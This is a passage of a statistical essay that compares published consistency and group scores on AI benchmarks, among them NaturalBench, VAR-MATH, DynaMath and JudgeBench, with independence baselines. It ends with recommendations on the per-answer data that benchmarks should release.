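Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few runs the expected score is above the floor even if all tasks are equally hard. Princeton's *Methodology*, a page that accompanies the online results, gives a different formula. For each task, it divides the variance of an agent's runs by p(1 − p) and subtracts the result from 1. The variance has the usual correction for small samples, so the ratio is above 1 whenever the runs disagree, apart from the effect of a small constant. The page sets negative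 scores to zero, so a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 otherwise, and four passes out of five count the same as three.

| Chance of success on every task | Floor, (2A − 1)² | Expected score, five runs | Expected score, formula on the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

According to the published paper, four readers found a mistake in an earlier version's calculation of outcome consistency. Anyone comparing scores from the paper and the website should first check which formula produced them.

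The dependence on accuracy affects how to read some of the paper's findings. Smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones on consistency. This could be partly arithmetic, because an agent's floor falls from 0.36 to 0 as its accuracy rises from 20% to 50%. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that these models failed so often that their failures became consistent.

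Comparing agents with the same accuracy avoids this problem, because the floor is the same for both. Rabanser and colleagues make such a comparison when they argue that reliability matters separately from capability, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and restrict than one that fails on different tasks each time. They also acknowledge that their way of separating the two is one of several.

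Temperature settings also differed between agents. The temperature was set to zero where possible, so that any variation would come from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. A gap in consistency between reasoning models and the others may therefore reflect how randomly their words were sampled.

The same study measures sensitivity to wording separately, as accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that lost 30 tasks when the wording changed and gained 30 others would get the full score. The experiment includes five runs of each original task and five paraphrases, so its data could be used to estimate the separate effects of wording and random variation. However, the paraphrases imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so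 they may be harder than the originals as well as worded differently.

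## How do published group scores compare with the baseline?

Papers that report group scores rarely compare them with an independence baseline, but some publish enough numbers to calculate one. The table below covers five such papers. In *NaturalBench*, each group has two questions about each of two pictures. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaces the numbers in competition mathematics problems with variables and generates up to five versions of each. *DynaMath* (2024) has ten versions of each of 501 mathematics questions, most of which come with a figure that also changes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and showed them each pair in both orders. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reordered the options of 300 exam questions for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead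 of writing text.

Every baseline and excess in this section is calculated from the published numbers. Asterisks mark the other calculated figures in the table.

| Test and model | Variants per group | Does the correct answer change? | Accuracy | Baseline | Group score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NaturalBench*, people | 4 | Yes | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.1% | +1.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 4 | Yes | 86.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% | +0.1 |
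| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | Yes | 83.2% | 47.9% | 47.3% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | Yes | 81.6% | 44.3% | 39.6% | −4.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, AMC 2023, o4-mini-high | 5 | Usually | 98.2% | 91.3% | 93.4% | +2.1 |
| AMC 2023, Light-R1-7B-DS | 5 | Usually | 75.8% | 25.0% | 54.9% | +29.9 |
| AIME 2025, o4-mini-high | 5 or 1 | Usually | 87.0% | 56.0% | 76.7% | +20.7 |
| *DynaMath*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | Usually | 64.8% | 1.3% | 35.3% | +34.0 |
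| Qwen2-VL-72B | 10 | Usually | 55.1% | 0.3% | 28.3% | +28.0 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 2 | Position only | 93.1% / 93.4%* | 87.0% | 92.9% | +5.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 2 | Position only | 78.0% / 81.1%* | 63.3% | 74.0% | +10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | Position only | 70.9% / 90.3%* | 64.0% | 68.3% | +4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | Position only | 81.7% / 61.1%* | 50.0% | 58.3% | +8.3 |
| *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Jev 1.13 | 8 | Letter only | 86.4% | 31% | about 80%* | about +49 |

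Each judge has two accuracies, one when the better response is shown first and one when it is shown second. The amounts by which group scores exceed the baseline are not comparable across tests, because scores can exceed it by more when groups are larger, and some tests contain a wider mix of easy and hard items.

### Two questions about two pictures

For yes/no questions, the correct answers in a *NaturalBench* group follow this pattern:

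| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | yes | no |
| Picture 2 | no | yes |

The benchmark reports accuracy on single answers and three stricter scores. *Question accuracy* requires the right answer to a question for both pictures, *image accuracy* requires the right answers to both questions about a picture, and *group accuracy* requires all four answers to be right.

A model that always answers yes scores zero on all three. A model that ignores the pictures and answers yes to question 1 and no to question 2 gets both answers right for picture 1 and both wrong for picture 2, so its image accuracy is 50% and its question accuracy is zero. Low question accuracy compared with image accuracy is therefore a sign that a model's answers depend more on the question than on the picture.

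In all but one of the published *NaturalBench* results, the model's question accuracy is below its image accuracy. The researchers attribute this to models repeating the same answer whatever the picture shows, and they report preferences for "Yes" and for option B.

Squaring GPT-4o's accuracy of 81.6% gives a baseline of 66.6% for any pair of answers. Its image accuracy is almost the same, at 66.4%, but its question accuracy is 64.4%, 2.2 points below the baseline. A general preference for "Yes" would lower both scores equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them. GPT-4o must also have default answers that vary with the question, unless the mix of easy and hard cases differs between the two kinds of pair.

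The deficits are much larger for older models. The smaller version of BLIP-2 has an accuracy of 56.2%, so its baseline for pairs is 31.6%. Its question accuracy is 14.0% and its image accuracy is 17.1%, so it gave the same answer to both members of a pair far more often than it would if its errors were independent.

The researchers also measured how much the models would improve without their preferences for particular answers. A model gives each of two candidate answers a probability and normally chooses the more probable one. The researchers moved the cut-off for each question until the model gave different answers for the two pictures. This raised GPT-4o's question accuracy from 65.0% to 94.0% and its group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. For LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, question accuracy rose from 38.6% to 86.2% and group accuracy from 14.4% to 49.7%.

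Part of the gain comes from a higher chance level, as it did for group matching on Winoground. Forcing a model to give different answers for the two pictures raises its chance of guessing both correctly from 1/4 to 1/2. For whole groups, the chance level rises from 1/16 to 1/6. But 94.0% is far above 50%, so GPT-4o's probabilities nearly always moved in the right direction when the picture changed, even when its answer did not. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment departs from the original task, since users normally ask about one picture at a time.

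**People and models.** *NaturalBench* stresses how far models lag behind people. GPT-4o's group accuracy is 52.5 points below the human score, but its accuracy on single answers is only 15.9 points lower. Raising the single-answer accuracies to the fourth power gives baselines of 90.4% for people and 44.3% for GPT-4o, so accuracy alone would produce a gap of 46 points in group accuracy. The other 6.5 points arise because people exceed their baseline and GPT-4o falls short of its own. The paper is right that people do better, but the gap is this large mostly because each group requires four correct answers.

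GPT-4o's group score is 4.7 points below the baseline, a gap too large to be due to chance. The test has 7,600 English samples, or 1,900 groups, so if errors were independent, the score would usually fall within about 1.2 points of the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are both within that range. Their errors may still be dependent, since the effects of repeated answers and uneven difficulty can cancel out.

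The top models rank in the same order by accuracy and by group accuracy, but some models with similar accuracy switch order. InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus gets 75.5% of single answers right and gets every answer right in 23.4% of groups. The smaller of the two Llama 3.2 Vision models gets 75.1% of single answers right but completes more groups, 26.8%. InternVL's group score is 9.1 points below its baseline, and Llama's is 5.0 points below.

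### Mathematics problems with changed numbers

Mathematics competitions publish their problems, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Yao and colleagues tried to detect this by changing the numbers in the problems. For example, one problem asks how far from city A two cyclists will meet, and each version gives them different speeds. The paper's *loose* score is per-variant accuracy averaged over the versions of each problem, and its *strict* score is the group score.

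The new numbers usually change the answer, but not always. In one problem, a frog jumps along a number line and the model must find the probability that it lands on 10. The answer is the same for every target number the researchers used, so a model that had memorized it would pass the whole group.

Yao and colleagues report that the scores of 7-billion-parameter models fell by an average of 47.9% on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American school competition. On problems from the harder AIME, scores fell by 58.8% for 2024 and 72.9% for 2025. These figures compare accuracy on the original version of each problem with success on all versions, of which there are up to five. Even a model that had never seen the originals would score lower on the second measure.

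The loose score gives a fairer comparison because it also counts single answers. Calculated from the published declines, the same six models' loose scores fell by an average of about 15% on the AMC problems, 16% on AIME 2024 and 14% on AIME 2025. Changing the numbers in the problems therefore had a similar proportional effect on all three tests. The much steeper falls on the AIME come from applying an all-or-nothing rule where the models are less accurate.

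The baseline also changes how individual models' scores can be interpreted. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6% on the original AMC problems and 54.9% under the strict rule, which Yao and colleagues cite as a sign of fragile generalization. But its loose score was 75.8%, a drop of 2.8 points, which is less than the original score's standard deviation of 6.3 points. If its errors had been independent, 75.8% accuracy would have produced a strict score of 25.0%, less than half the actual one. The evidence of memorization is stronger for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, whose accuracy on single answers fell from 36.9% to 22.7%.

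Yao and colleagues separate the two effects. They use the loose score to study contamination and note that Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which fell by only 2.6%, seems resistant to contamination. But they recommend the strict score as the main measure, and the large declines in their summary are in the strict score.

The strict score can also reverse the order of two models. Light-R1-7B-DS is ahead of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on the original AMC problems and on the loose score, but behind it on the strict score (54.9% vs. 57.0%). The versions were generated from fewer than 40 problems, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

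For the smaller models, Yao and colleagues collected 16 answers to every version. To estimate the strict score, they repeatedly drew one answer per version at random and checked whether all the drawn answers were right. Because they drew the answers separately, events within a particular run could not link them. The excess over the baseline must therefore arise because a model's chance of success was high on every version of some problems and low on every version of others. Those differences may reflect how hard the problems were or what the model had learned.

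The researchers could also use the same 16 answers to measure how much of the inconsistency comes from changing the numbers. They could draw five answers to a single version and calculate how often all five are right. If that score were also close to 55% for Light-R1-7B-DS, its failures would be due mostly to random variation between answers rather than to the changed numbers. The paper does not report this comparison.

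The baselines are somewhat uncertain because the group sizes are inferred. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, 25 of which contain numbers that the researchers could replace, and the full set has 130 questions. Since 25 × 5 + 5 = 130, the other five problems probably form groups of one. The table assumes this, which gives o4-mini-high a baseline of 56.0%. If every problem had five versions, the baseline would be 49.8%.

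*DynaMath* uses a program to generate ten versions of each question, changing details such as the numbers, the shape of a graph or the colour of a curve. The models date from 2024, but the results show that the baseline becomes very small in large groups, falling to 1.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model scores far above its own baseline, so exceeding it tells us almost nothing.

*DynaMath* measures robustness by dividing the group score by accuracy. The ratio is 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 0.51 for Qwen2-VL-72B, 0.33 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.26 for InternVL2-8B. The researchers conclude that closed models are more robust than open ones and that robustness increases with model size.

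As noted earlier, however, this ratio also depends on accuracy. A fairer comparison uses the beta distribution from the *τ-bench* example to find the correlation that would produce each model's two scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Group score | Ratio (calculated) | Implied phi (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
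| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.1% | 13.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| InternVL2-8B | 39.7% | 10.4% | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The ratios differ by a factor of two, but the correlations are all between 0.49 and 0.60, and an open model has the highest. With 501 items, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The closed models are more accurate, but these scores are only weak evidence that the closed models are also more robust at a given accuracy. The larger version of each open model has a somewhat higher correlation than the smaller one.

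Other results in *DynaMath* are better evidence that models are sensitive to changes between versions of a question. When the researchers repeated the same question, GPT-4o gave the same answer 94.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B 98.9%, so random variation explains little of the difference between versions. For 21.8% of the questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed others on every repeat. In one example, it could read the graph of an absolute value function centred on the origin, but usually failed when the graph was shifted. The independence baseline could not have revealed this pattern, because detecting it requires repeated answers to the same version.

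### Judges that see both orders

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Some judges favour the response in a particular position, so evaluators show each pair twice, in opposite orders. *JudgeBench* (2024) counts a judgment as correct if the judge picks the better response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. The test's 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, which reduces differences in style.

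*JudgeBench* describes GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing. The chance level is 50% for a judge that picks a response at random and keeps it when the order changes, but only 25% for one that guesses again for each order. If GPT-4o called no ties, its average accuracy in a single order could have been anything from 50.9% to 75.4%, and would have been 71.3% if its errors were independent.

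The same issue affects the comparison with *reward models*, which score each response separately. A reward model's choice does not depend on the order, so its result is an ordinary accuracy with a chance level of 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of the reward models both scored 64.29%, and *JudgeBench* concludes that reward models perform on par with much more powerful language models. Assuming no ties, Claude's accuracy in a single order was at least 64.29%, and would have been about 80% if its errors in the two orders were independent. The comparison is fair for a user who needs the same verdict in both orders, but it may understate how often Claude recognizes the better response.

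*JudgeBench*'s main tables do not list accuracy for each order, which is needed to calculate a baseline. For newer judges on the same 350 pairs, Li and colleagues report how often each judge was right in both orders, how often it chose the first position both times, and how often it chose the second both times. A judge that chooses the first position both times is right only when the better response is first. Its accuracy with the better response first is therefore the share of pairs it got right in both orders plus the share where it chose the first position both times. The same calculation works for the second position.

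GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 58.3% of pairs. It chose whichever response came first on 82 pairs and whichever came second on 10, so its accuracy was 81.7% with the better response first and 61.1% with it second. The baseline is 50.0%, so the excess is 8.3 points. A model can therefore have both a strong position preference and a positive excess, as in the earlier example of a model that answers A whenever it doesn't know.

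Other studies support this explanation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts that people had already rated. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which text was easier to understand, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps between human ratings, and for 96% in the quarter with the largest gaps. A test's overall score therefore depends partly on how many of its pairs are close.

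Brocai and Becker also checked whether agreement between orders predicts how well a judge reproduces the human ranking. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the correlation was 0.56 for all pairs (not statistically significant) and 0.90 for the pairs furthest apart. They argue that an inconsistent verdict on two nearly equal texts does little harm to a ranking.

The baseline helps in comparing judges with similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had a calculated average accuracy of 80.6% over both positions, slightly above Jev's 79.6%. But Jev had the higher group score, with both orders right on 74.0% of pairs to Gemini's 68.3%. Gemini chose the second position both times on 77 pairs, compared with 25 for Jev.

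A judge may also change its verdict at random, even when the order stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this by sending each original prompt twice. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they altered the prompt.

The correction matters because some judges vary much more than others. Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated its verdict on only 90.7% of the prompts taken from preference datasets, so about 9% of its verdicts would change even if it had no position preference. Six of the eight decision models in the study, which return probabilities as Jev does, repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical language model from 2026 on eight of eleven tests before the correction, but on only three after it.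 Beyond the changes caused by repetition alone, swapping the responses changed 8% of Jev's verdicts and at most 6% of the verdicts of any 2026 language model.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* found a similar contrast for multiple-choice questions. Jev 1.13 lost 1.1% of its initially correct answers over eight requests with the options in the original order, and 8.7%, or 23 questions, over eight requests with the options reordered. With reordering, it therefore answered about 241 of the 300 questions correctly every time, which is the 80% in the table. If its errors were independent, the figure would have been about 31%. Jev mostly gets the same questions right each time, but reordering the options causes failures that repeating the request does not.

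Several recent studies measure consistency but do not publish the data needed to calculate the baseline. Lukassen and colleagues' main results give the changes in verdicts but not the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders. Brocai and Becker report agreement between orders but not the accuracy in each order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) deliberately works without correct labels, so it can measure whether a judge agrees with itself but not whether it is right.

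Measuring agreement without labels can miss many errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of financial questions and scored how well the answers agreed. About 60% of the wrong answers had an agreement score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The study does not report how often all the versions were answered correctly, so it has no group score either.

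### The product as a prediction

In the tests so far, each group contains variants of one problem, so an easy problem tends to be easy in every version. Researchers have also used the product rule to predict success on several different tasks at once. The difficulties of those tasks are less closely related, so the product may fit better.

*Curse of Instructions* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2024) tested models on writing tasks with up to ten instructions, each of which a program could check. The share of responses that followed every instruction was close to the success rate per instruction raised to the power of the number of instructions. With ten instructions, GPT-4o followed all of them 15% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. If the product rule is exact, these scores imply success rates of about 83% and 92% per instruction.

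The researchers then asked the models to check and revise their responses. GPT-4o's score doubled to 31%, and Claude's rose to 58%. By the same calculation, their success rates per instruction rose by about six and three percentage points, respectively. A user who needs all ten instructions followed would get that result from GPT-4o twice as often, but this requires only a modest improvement on each instruction.

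The success rate must come from prompts with the same number of instructions as the group being scored. Harada and colleagues found that models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows, so a rate measured on single instructions would give too high a prediction for a list of ten.

A close fit does not prove that the failures are independent. All the instructions apply to the same response, so cutting it short may break several of them, which raises the group score for a given success rate per instruction. Two instructions can also conflict, such as a word limit and a request for many sections, which lowers the group score. Differences in difficulty between types of instruction would also lower it, compared with a prediction from pooled accuracy. The fit may be close because these effects are small or because they cancel.

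**Chained problems.** Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They compared the share of chains that a model solved with the product of its accuracies on the two problems when they were given separately:

reasoning gap = accuracy on chains − accuracy on first problem × accuracy on second problem

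For example, a model that solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second should solve 72% of the chains. If it solves 60%, the gap is −12 points.

The product fitted poorly for most of the models, which solved fewer chains than it predicted. The gap was larger for smaller, cheaper and mathematics-specialized models. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to weak reasoning on the second problem and distraction by the longer text. They conclude from the comparison with the product that standard scores hide differences between models.

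A negative gap is easier to interpret here than in a group of variants. The two problems in a chain are different, so there is little reason to expect similar difficulty to raise the score. But the gap does not measure dependence alone. A model may solve the second problem less often just because it follows another one, and accuracies measured on each problem separately would not include that effect. To isolate dependence, the researchers would need the accuracy on each problem within the longer prompt, including the second problem when the first answer was wrong.

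**Errors shared by two models.** Zhang and colleagues used the product to predict how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would both be wrong. On the 4,264 cases that both models answered, they expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. They compared this with the 159 cases in which both models were wrong and highly consistent, which is 3.5 times as many. However, the 45 appears to be the expected number of all shared errors, whether or not the models were consistent. There were 282 shared errors in total, about 6.3 times the expected number.

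Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing two models' answers will not reliably detect shared errors. This is true whatever causes the errors, as with coincident failures in software, and hard questions alone could produce many of them.

### What a benchmark should release

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from working with summary tables. A benchmark could remove much of it by releasing one row for every answer, with the following information:

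| Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | Separate accuracies for each variant type, and error bars from whole groups |
| The correct label of that variant | A baseline that accounts for a preference for one answer or position |
| The group it belongs to | The right baseline for each group size |
| Which run it came from | A comparison between changing the variant and repeating it |

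Results on the correctness of each variant should distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6 27B returned usable verdicts in both orders for only 263 of the 350 *JudgeBench* pairs. It was right in both orders on 63.1% of all pairs, counting failures as errors, which works out to 84% of the 263 pairs with two usable verdicts. Service failures can therefore be mistaken for inconsistency in the judge.

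With the correct labels, an evaluator could calculate GPT-4o's accuracy on *NaturalBench* separately for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. That would show how much of its deficit comes from a general preference for yes. In the mathematics tests, the labels would identify problems like the frog's, where the answer stays the same when the numbers change. Releasing the model's answers would also help, because a wrong answer that repeats across versions suggests a different problem from one that changes.

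Every row needs an item identifier that shows which group it belongs to, even when the item has only one variant. Without these identifiers, readers have to infer from the total of 130 questions that some AIME groups contain a single problem.

A benchmark should include at least two runs of every variant, each with its own random seed, and more for models whose answers vary a lot. The rows should list each run separately, not an average or a majority vote.
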